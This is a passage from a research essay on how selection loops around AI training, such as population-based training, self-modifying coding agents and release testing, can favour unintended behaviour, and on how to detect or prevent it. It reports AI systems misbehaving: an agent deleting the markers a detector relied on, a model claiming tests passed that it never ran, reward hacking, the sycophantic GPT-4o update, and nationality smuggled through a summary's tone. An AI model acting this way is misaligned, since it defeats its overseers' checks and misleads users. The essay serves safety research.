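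Each learner kept the original model's weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. A replaced learner received a better learner's additional weights, and for each hyperparameter it either kept its own value or took the better learner's, with equal probability. Because scores on small validation sets are noisy, the replacement rule was more cautious than truncation selection. It replaced a learner only if that learner was in the bottom quarter and trailed the best one by more than a standard deviation of the population's scores and by more than 5% of the best score. In the main run on logic puzzles, there were 82 replacements among eight learners, or about 10 each.

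To isolate the effect of copying, the researchers also ran a version that never altered any hyperparameters. With well-chosen settings, it did about as well as full PBT. With the deliberately poor settings, it reached 70.1%, compared with 76.4% for full PBT and 40.9% for separate runs. Copying weights alone can therefore have a large effect on language models, at least on their scores.

The copying also made the population more uniform. With well-chosen settings, the learners with the best and worst validation scores had test accuracies of 77.8% and 77.5% in the copying-only version, compared with 78.0% and 73.0% in the separate runs. We would expect this smaller gap if copying had left the learners closely related. But learners with similar scores can have different habits, and the experiment mainly measured accuracy and task completion. The experiment is direct evidence that PBT works on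 language models, but it leaves open whether PBT changed what they pursue.

The set-up also lacked the incentive that drove the earlier results. The validation tasks were fixed, so a model could not make later tasks easier through its answers to earlier ones. In the news simulation, by contrast, each learner's score depended on the users it had helped to shape. A language model would face a similar incentive if the outer loop scored it on conversations with returning users.

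Flaws in the score are a more immediate concern. The original logic puzzles had several. In two arithmetic games, the checker accepted operators that the rules did not allow. In a sliding-tile puzzle, about half the boards were impossible, so a model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the points. Xu and colleagues fixed these problems before their main experiments. Selection would not have protected against them, because the same checker supplied both the training reward and the selection score, and a learner that exploited a flaw would have improved on both.

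In one of the simulated worlds, the training reward and the selection score measured different things. The reward was the share of checks that the agent passed, so passing three out of four earned 0.75. The score counted a task only if the agent passed every check. An agent that collected partial credit without finishing any task could therefore do well in the inner loop and badly in the outer loop, so selection would work against this way of gaming the reward. In the other simulated world, a language model judged parts of the agent's work for both the reward and the score, so an agent that learned to impress the judge would have raised both.

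There is one small sign that selection acted on the measurement itself. In the run with poor settings, the evaluation temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words when tested, fell from 0.1 to a median of 0.057, near the minimum allowed, 0.05. A lower temperature may have raised the score by making the answers more reliable, but with only eight related learners, it could also have drifted there by chance. The effect on behaviour is probably trivial, but an outer loop can make this kind of change, while gradient descent on the training reward cannot.

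### Evolution strategies and merging

An evolution strategy keeps a single model. At each step it makes N copies, adds random noise to the weights of each, and measures their rewards. It then moves the original model in a weighted average of the random directions:

θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σ Zₙ εₙ,

where εₙ is the noise added to copy n, Zₙ is that copy's reward relative to the others, and α is the step size. The method then discards the copies. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to all the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 copies at a time. On an arithmetic puzzle, it raised the accuracy of one three-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning method they tried.

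Qiu and colleagues also looked at side effects. They rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one, whether or not they were correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes hacked this reward by producing a few nonsense symbols. This stopped only when the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. The evolution strategy earned similar rewards without the penalty, and the researchers saw no hacking. They tested each setting in only four runs, so they could have missed rarer failures.

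Their explanation is that an evolution strategy improves the average reward across many slightly altered copies of a model. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1 in one out of ten copies and nothing in the other nine, while an honest solution earns 0.6 in every copy. The averages are 0.1 and 0.6, so the method moves towards the honest solution. They present the deeper reasons for the difference as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

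This result counts against the idea that selection makes unintended behaviour more likely in general, but it does not carry over to PBT. PBT's outer loop copies individual winners, so in the same example it would copy the learner that earned 1. Averaging also would not help with a hack that still works after small changes to the weights. In the unit tests, selection overrode the inner loop's training objective, but an evolution strategy has no inner loop and therefore no separate objective to override.

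Model merging combines the weights of several trained networks. The simplest method averages the weights of several trained versions of a model. Akiba and colleagues (2025) instead used evolution to find good ways to merge models. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* treats merging as related to PBT, with recombination replacing copying and mutation.

Inheritance is harder to predict in merged models than in PBT. A merged model might keep a habit from one source model, show it more weakly, or lose it, depending on how the weights interact. If the search scored merged models only on mathematics, the scores would not reflect changes in other behavior, such as how readily a model admits that it doesn't know something. This argument rests on an analogy with hitchhiking traits, and testing it would mean measuring such habits in the source models and in the merged models that the search kept and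 rejected.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Selection can also act on the software built around a language model. A coding agent consists of a model and a program that provides tools, such as a file editor, and instructions for approaching a task. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let such agents edit their own programs. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes on coding tasks instead of requiring a proof.

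It starts with one agent in an archive and repeats the following steps:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds that feature to a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, with more tasks for those that do well, and archives it if it can still edit code.

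The underlying language model never changes. Only the program passes from parent to child, so there is no inner loop of gradient descent to oppose or support what selection favours. Low-scoring agents stay in the archive, unlike the weak learners in PBT, and some of them had important descendants. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on a test of real software problems rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best agent from that run also solved 28.9% of a different set of programming exercises, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. Most of what selection had preserved was therefore useful beyond the test used for scoring.

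A smaller experiment in the same paper gave a different result. The language model sometimes made up a tool call and its output instead of running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. The researchers set the system to fix this and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on whether it avoided made-up tool calls and used real ones throughout three tasks.

To make the made-up calls detectable, the agent's program put special markers around the record of every real tool call. If the markers also appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the markers from its program, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the model could still make up calls. Another agent scored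 1.67 with legitimate improvements, such as deleting tool output from the text when no tool had run.

This is direct evidence that a selection process on modern AI agents can give its highest score to behaviour that defeats the designers' purpose. It is weaker evidence that selection produced the behaviour. A language model wrote the offending change in a single edit, before the changed agent had received any score, and a coding agent asked once to fix the problem might have done the same. Selection contributed only afterwards, when the agent's perfect score made it a more likely parent. Researchers could test how much this mattered by running the same number of modifications with parents chosen at random and comparing how many agents end up without the markers.

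The agents could not see the code that checked for made-up calls. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of hacking was more common when agents could see that code, so hiding it evidently helped. It was not enough, because the check relied on something the agent could still change. The researchers found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the main coding experiments, but they warn that repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment if the tests leave out properties such as safety.

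Later systems have changed what the score measures and which traits selection can favour. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes one of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, as a response to the mismatch between an agent's benchmark performance and its ability to improve itself. The machine rates an agent by what its descendants achieve as a group. This resembles a longer interval in PBT, because a change that lowers an agent's own score can still spread if its descendants benefit. It should make selection less greedy, but it also lets selection favour traits whose effects appear only several generations later.

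In *Hyperagents* (2026), another successor, agents can also modify the procedure they use to modify one another. *Hyperagents* tests this against a version in which the original procedure stays fixed. Letting agents modify the procedure is comparable to letting children in PBT inherit an internal reward, since a child can receive a new way of producing changes along with the changes themselves. A bias in that procedure would then affect every later generation, including through edits that no test had yet rewarded.

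Other work focuses on the score. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that a fixed test leaves these systems open to reward hacking and to the biases of whatever judges them. The paper's system evolves the evaluators as well as the agents, and adopts a new evaluator only if it agrees well enough with independent facts. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions AIDE², a system that keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation. Both approaches are sensible responses to the missing markers. However, the hidden evaluation would have to examine something outside the agent's control, because the agent that removed the markers did so even though the checking code was hidden from it.

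### The sycophantic GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the updated model and why it released it.

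The inner loop was reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable. This is ordinary reward hacking or something close to it, and would happen with a single model and no selection.

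The outer loop was OpenAI's release process. Staff tested many small changes to training separately, combined the ones that looked good, and evaluated the resulting model. The evaluation included automated tests, hands-on use by experts, and an A/B test that compared the ratings and usage of a small group of users given the new model with those of other users. The automated test results looked good and users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI released the model because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

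The behaviour clearly moved away from what OpenAI intended, since its published guidelines for the model discourage sycophancy. But the case resembles PBT only loosely, because people chose between a new model and the existing one using several kinds of evidence. Nothing suggests that selection made the new model more sycophantic than training already had. Selection failed to filter out the problem, partly because the A/B test and the new training reward both depended on whether users liked the answers. The same would happen in PBT if a flaw raised both the training reward and the selection score.

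OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, each with new post-training. If the company had several candidates for each update and always released the one that users rated highest, flattery could increase from one update to the next even if training left it unchanged on average. The Price equation can separate the effect of selection from that of training. Suppose training raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to an average of 18% across the candidates, and the company releases one that flatters in 20% of its answers. Training then accounts for eight percentage points of the increase and selection for two. The calculation requires the rate of flattery in the rejected candidates as well as in the released model, and OpenAI's account gives neither.

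In its first statement about the update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A brief trial can show whether people like flattery now, but not whether months of it are good for them or change what they like. If it does change what they like, the users who rate the next model will already have been influenced by the last one, as in the simulated news site. Testing this would require keeping some users on a less flattering model for several months, then giving them and the other users the same new model and comparing the two groups' ratings.

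## How can the shift be detected or prevented?

Selection can favour a learner for changing its environment only if that learner, or a copy of it, is there to benefit afterwards. To target this condition, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* proposes context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the next learner gets the benefit.

### Context swapping

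The method needs one copy of the environment for each of the N learners. If we number both from 0, learner i at step t occupies copy

j = (i + t) mod N.

Each learner makes one observation, takes one action and receives one reward, then moves to the next copy, returning to the first copy after the last. With five learners, for example, learner 3 acts in copy 3 at step 0 and in copy 4 at step 1, when learner 2 takes over copy 3. Learner 2 follows learner 3 in this way throughout the run.

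In the prisoner's dilemma test, a learner would then play against the previous action of the learner ahead of it instead of its own. If learner 3 cooperates, it gives up 1/2 and learner 2 gets the bonus of 1. PBT ranks learners against each other, so learner 3 loses ground both ways. If pᵢ is the probability that learner i cooperates, its expected reward is

pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ/2 − 1/2.

With swapping, a learner's own cooperation only lowers its score, at a rate of 1/2. Without swapping, it raised the score at a rate of roughly 0.3 when the interval was one step.

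The paper's condition is that N should exceed the interval T, so that no learner spends more than one step in any copy between two outer steps. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't need a condition this strict, because the bonus there lasts only one step and another learner always collects it. Where changes last longer, the condition may be too weak, because a learner that survives several outer steps returns to each copy every N steps. It can then collect some of the benefit it left behind, although all the other learners will have had a turn at it first.

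In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. It also worked on the two control algorithms. Q-learning, which had failed in a third of its earlier runs, passed every run with swapping. Q-learning involves no ranking, so swapping must work for a different reason there. It breaks the link between an agent's present action and the previous action in its environment, and the agent then estimates that defection is better.

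The exceptions came from small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of 1, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time, even though N was well above T. Chance is a likely cause. If scores were random, everyone in a population of 10 would descend from a single learner after about 32 outer steps on average, compared with about 3,300 for a population of 1,000. At an interval of 1, 32 outer steps include only 32 gradient steps, too few to change a policy much at a learning rate of 0.1. A cooperative lineage could therefore take over by luck, leaving no defectors to select.

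### Why it failed on the news site

Swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift on the simulated news site when the recommenders trained with PBT. Without PBT, it mainly made them learn worse. The paper describes the method as unsuitable there because the copies of the site diverge as each recommender changes its own users. The same type of user might come to prefer sport in one copy and politics in another, and a network whose only input is the user's type can't predict both correctly.

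This failure also gives some reason to doubt that PBT's extra shift came from a revealed incentive. If copying had favoured recommenders for what they did to their own users, giving those users to rivals should have weakened the advantage. The result is easier to explain if much of the extra shift came from faster learning, which swapping doesn't remove. The evidence isn't conclusive, because swapping also made the prediction task harder.

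Swapping also requires that learners can take over from one another at any step, which is awkward for an agent with memory or one halfway through a conversation. Swapping suits only cases where designers want a myopic learner, so it would be a poor choice for ordinary reinforcement learning, where they want an agent to experience the later results of its actions.

The copies must not influence one another either. This is easy in separate simulations but much harder with people. An online service could divide its users into groups and rotate its models among them, but users in different groups share articles and talk to each other. If a model's influence spread evenly to every group, all the models would benefit equally and PBT's ranking would not change. An outer loop that maximised each model's total reward, like the REINFORCE control, would still credit the model for that benefit. PBT could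 still favour a model whose influence reached the groups it would visit next before reaching the others. The experiments used a fixed rotation, and a random order would make such influence harder to exploit, but that is untested.

### Comparing runs with and without selection

Researchers can test whether an outer loop has changed what learners do by training the same population with and without it. The news-site experiment is a good model because it matched the random seeds of each pair of runs and compared the amount of shift at equal accuracy.

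The comparison is only as good as its performance measure, and accuracy on a learner's own users is a poor one because the learner can raise it by shifting those users. Suppose two groups of recommenders both predict 50% of clicks from users that no recommender has influenced. On their own users, the PBT group reaches 70% and the ordinary group 60%. The groups are equally good at the original task, so the extra 10 points must come from differences in how they have changed their users or how well they have adapted to them.

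Another check is to switch off the outer loop and continue training. In the prisoner's dilemma, gradient descent would gradually remove the cooperation, which would show that selection had been maintaining it. If a behaviour persists, the result is harder to interpret, because the learner may have inherited an internal reward that supports the behaviour, or its training objective may not discourage it.

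### Looking for incentives in a diagram

Researchers can also look for incentives before training by drawing a causal influence diagram, which has a node for each decision, event and reward, and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. Farquhar and colleagues use a criterion from Tom Everitt and others: an agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to a reward included in its objective.

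In a diagram of a myopic learner in the prisoner's dilemma, an arrow runs from the present action to the present reward. Another path runs from the present action through the next state to the next reward, but the objective doesn't count that reward, so the learner has no incentive to control the next state. To include PBT in the diagram, we can treat the learner's weights as the decision and its selection score as the reward. A path then runs from the weights to the second-to-last action, to the state that action leaves, and then to the scored reward. If the selection interval is one step, this path begins in the previous interval, so a diagram of a single interval would leave it out.

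*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* points out that a diagram of this kind shows that an incentive is present, but not whether training reveals it. The criterion also ignores the direction and size of an effect. Under context swapping, a path still leads from a learner's weights to its rank because its actions affect a rival's score, but the incentive is now to leave that rival a worse state.

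With N learners in random order, this adds 1/(N − 1) to the average pressure towards defection in the prisoner's dilemma, bringing it to about 0.61 with 10 learners and 0.501 with 1,000. The extra pressure is harmless in this game, but on a news site it would slightly favour recommenders that left users harder to predict.

### Changing how the outer loop selects

Designers could also change the outer loop itself. Only the first three of these options have been tested against unintended shift:

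| Option | Intended effect | Tested for this purpose? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context swapping | A rival gets the benefit | Yes, worked in the unit tests but not on the news site | Needs similar, independent copies |
| Longer intervals | Training has time to undo what selection favoured | Yes, in the unit tests | Can backfire with summed scores or inherited rewards |
| Smaller populations | Fewer extreme learners to copy | Yes, in the unit tests | More takeovers by chance |
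| Copying hyperparameters only | No direct selection of weights | No | Performed badly in 2017 |
| Scoring in fresh environments | Earlier influence earns nothing | No | Fails if the evaluation is too long |
| Held-out tests | Catch faults the score misses | No | Repeated use makes them a target |
| Several scores | One score offsets another's fault | No | No help if all share the fault |
| Separate lineages | Preserve different behaviours | No | Fewer learners in each group |

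Lengthening the interval between selection steps seems to have the fewest drawbacks, since it also tends to improve final performance. But it helps only if two conditions hold. Gradient descent must work against the unwanted behaviour, which it may not do when learners inherit an internal reward. The outer loop also must not add up rewards over the interval, as the REINFORCE control did.

Copying only hyperparameters would stop a cooperative learner from passing on its cooperation, because a defector that copied its learning rate would still be a defector. Low learning rates might still spread, since they preserve whatever cooperation a learner started with, but this effect should be much weaker. Performance would suffer badly, as PBT without weight copying did worse than random search in the 2017 ablation. Copying only hyperparameters also offers little protection if they include an internal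 reward.

Scoring learners in a fresh environment removes the benefit of their earlier actions, but their actions during the evaluation can still increase their later rewards. If each evaluation of the prisoner's dilemma starts from a random state and sums the rewards over k steps, the slope of the score with respect to the probability of cooperating is k/2 − 1, as it was for REINFORCE on summed reward, so only a one-step evaluation favours defection. For a recommender, using simulated users who never change would avoid the problem.

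Adding a second score can work in a similar way. At an interval of one step, as cooperation increases, the ordinary score rises at a rate of about 0.3, while a score from a random state falls at a rate of 0.5. A weighted average of the two favours defection when the second score gets more than 37.5% of the weight. In a real task, designers would have to guess which fault the second score should offset. Using several scores would not have exposed the flattery in GPT-4o if they all depended on whether users liked an answer.

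### Keeping a test in reserve

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why a test for bad aims is more useful for screening trained AIs than for training them. Suppose 10% of training attempts produce an aligned AI, meaning one with the aims its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones, but small changes to a misaligned AI's weights can make it pass. If developers add the test to the training loss, training will probably find those changes, so an AI that passes will still have about a 10% chance of being aligned. If they instead use the test only after training and discard every AI that fails, the chance rises to 50%, because equal numbers of aligned and misaligned AIs pass.

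PBT falls between these two cases. An outer loop that used the test at every step would discard learners that failed, but it would also copy those that passed and train the copies further, so a learner that had found a way around the test would spread. The post acknowledges a similar problem with ordinary validation, where developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next, though it expects much less overfitting than with direct training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues in response that some measures of alignment are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing, so developers need to consider each separately.

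Copying can make the test less useful even if PBT never uses it. Under the assumptions above, 18% of all AIs pass, so the chance that at least one of 20 independent learners passes is 98%. If all 20 come from one lineage and share the same aims and the same test result, the chance is 18%, and a failure means repeating the whole run.

The best argument for keeping separate lineages is that they leave developers with several different candidates to test at the end. Dividing a population into groups that never copy from each other does not reduce selection within a group. Some PBT variants already use groups to avoid greedy selection, but they let successful weights move between groups. Developers would have to stop these transfers to keep the lineages separate.

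### MONA

All these options leave the inner loop alone. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes the inner loop so that a myopic learner can still do useful long-term work. In each state s, the agent learns to pick the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's rating of the action's future usefulness.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in two settings besides the programming task. In one, a language model reviewed simulated loan applications. It first wrote a summary, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The correct answer matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using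 nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as cash flow alone allows, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its performance.

The other setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original project's released data. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and completed the task as intended in 99.9% of cases.

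These results used approval computed from a policy that already behaved as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, they still found planning horizons at which the agent performed well without cheating. Heath replaced the approval with classifiers trained to recognise intended and cheating behaviour. The best run showed no cheating but completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

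In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried making approval depend on outcomes, by basing it on the decisions that a separate, fixed model made from the agent's summaries. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led that model to use nationality, and the cheating returned. The researchers describe a range of ways to construct approval, from an overseer's own predictions to observing the full outcome, at which point MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

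### Would an outer loop undo it?

PBT normally ranks learners by outcomes, the information that MONA keeps out of approval. Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss PBT or any similar outer loop. They say only that they chose hyperparameters that worked for both methods and did not tune them to a particular quantity. In the post *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that MONA gives no guarantees, and that the kind of agent reinforcement learning selects for might still choose actions that commit its future selves to a plan. Their concern is about the agent's own reasoning, but PBT could favour cheating without any such reasoning.

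MONA can prevent the shift only if it reduces cheating at least as fast as selection spreads it. Suppose the top fifth of learners cheat in 12% of episodes and the bottom fifth in 2%. By the Price equation, replacing the bottom fifth with copies of the top fifth raises the population's rate of cheating by an average of two percentage points at each outer step. MONA would have to lower the rate by at least that much before the next step.

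One experiment suggests that MONA can remove a lot of cheating. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the trick in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. Long intervals would therefore help. But developers who need MONA because they can't detect cheating also can't measure either rate, so they wouldn't know how long the intervals need to be.

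The more serious risk is that PBT could alter MONA itself. Because MONA tends to earn less measured reward, PBT will tend to favour settings that make training less like MONA if it can change the planning horizon or the weight on approval. PBT could also corrupt a model that supplies the approval by copying and altering it according to outcomes. A commenter on the post expects a similar result from training a weaker approving model on outcomes, which would end up accepting whatever earns the most reward. Designers who combine the two methods should at least prevent PBT from changing the horizon and the source of approval.

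Ranking learners by MONA's own rewards has the same flaw. In the programming task, the rewards for the two steps add up to the total that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises. An outer loop that ranked learners by that total would favour those that wrote trivial tests and then passed them.

Context swapping might help. If each learner had to write code for tests that another learner had written, trivial tests would raise a rival's score, so PBT would favour learners whose tests were hard to pass. That would be useful as long as the separate reward for valid and correct tests kept them fair. No one has tried context swapping for this purpose.
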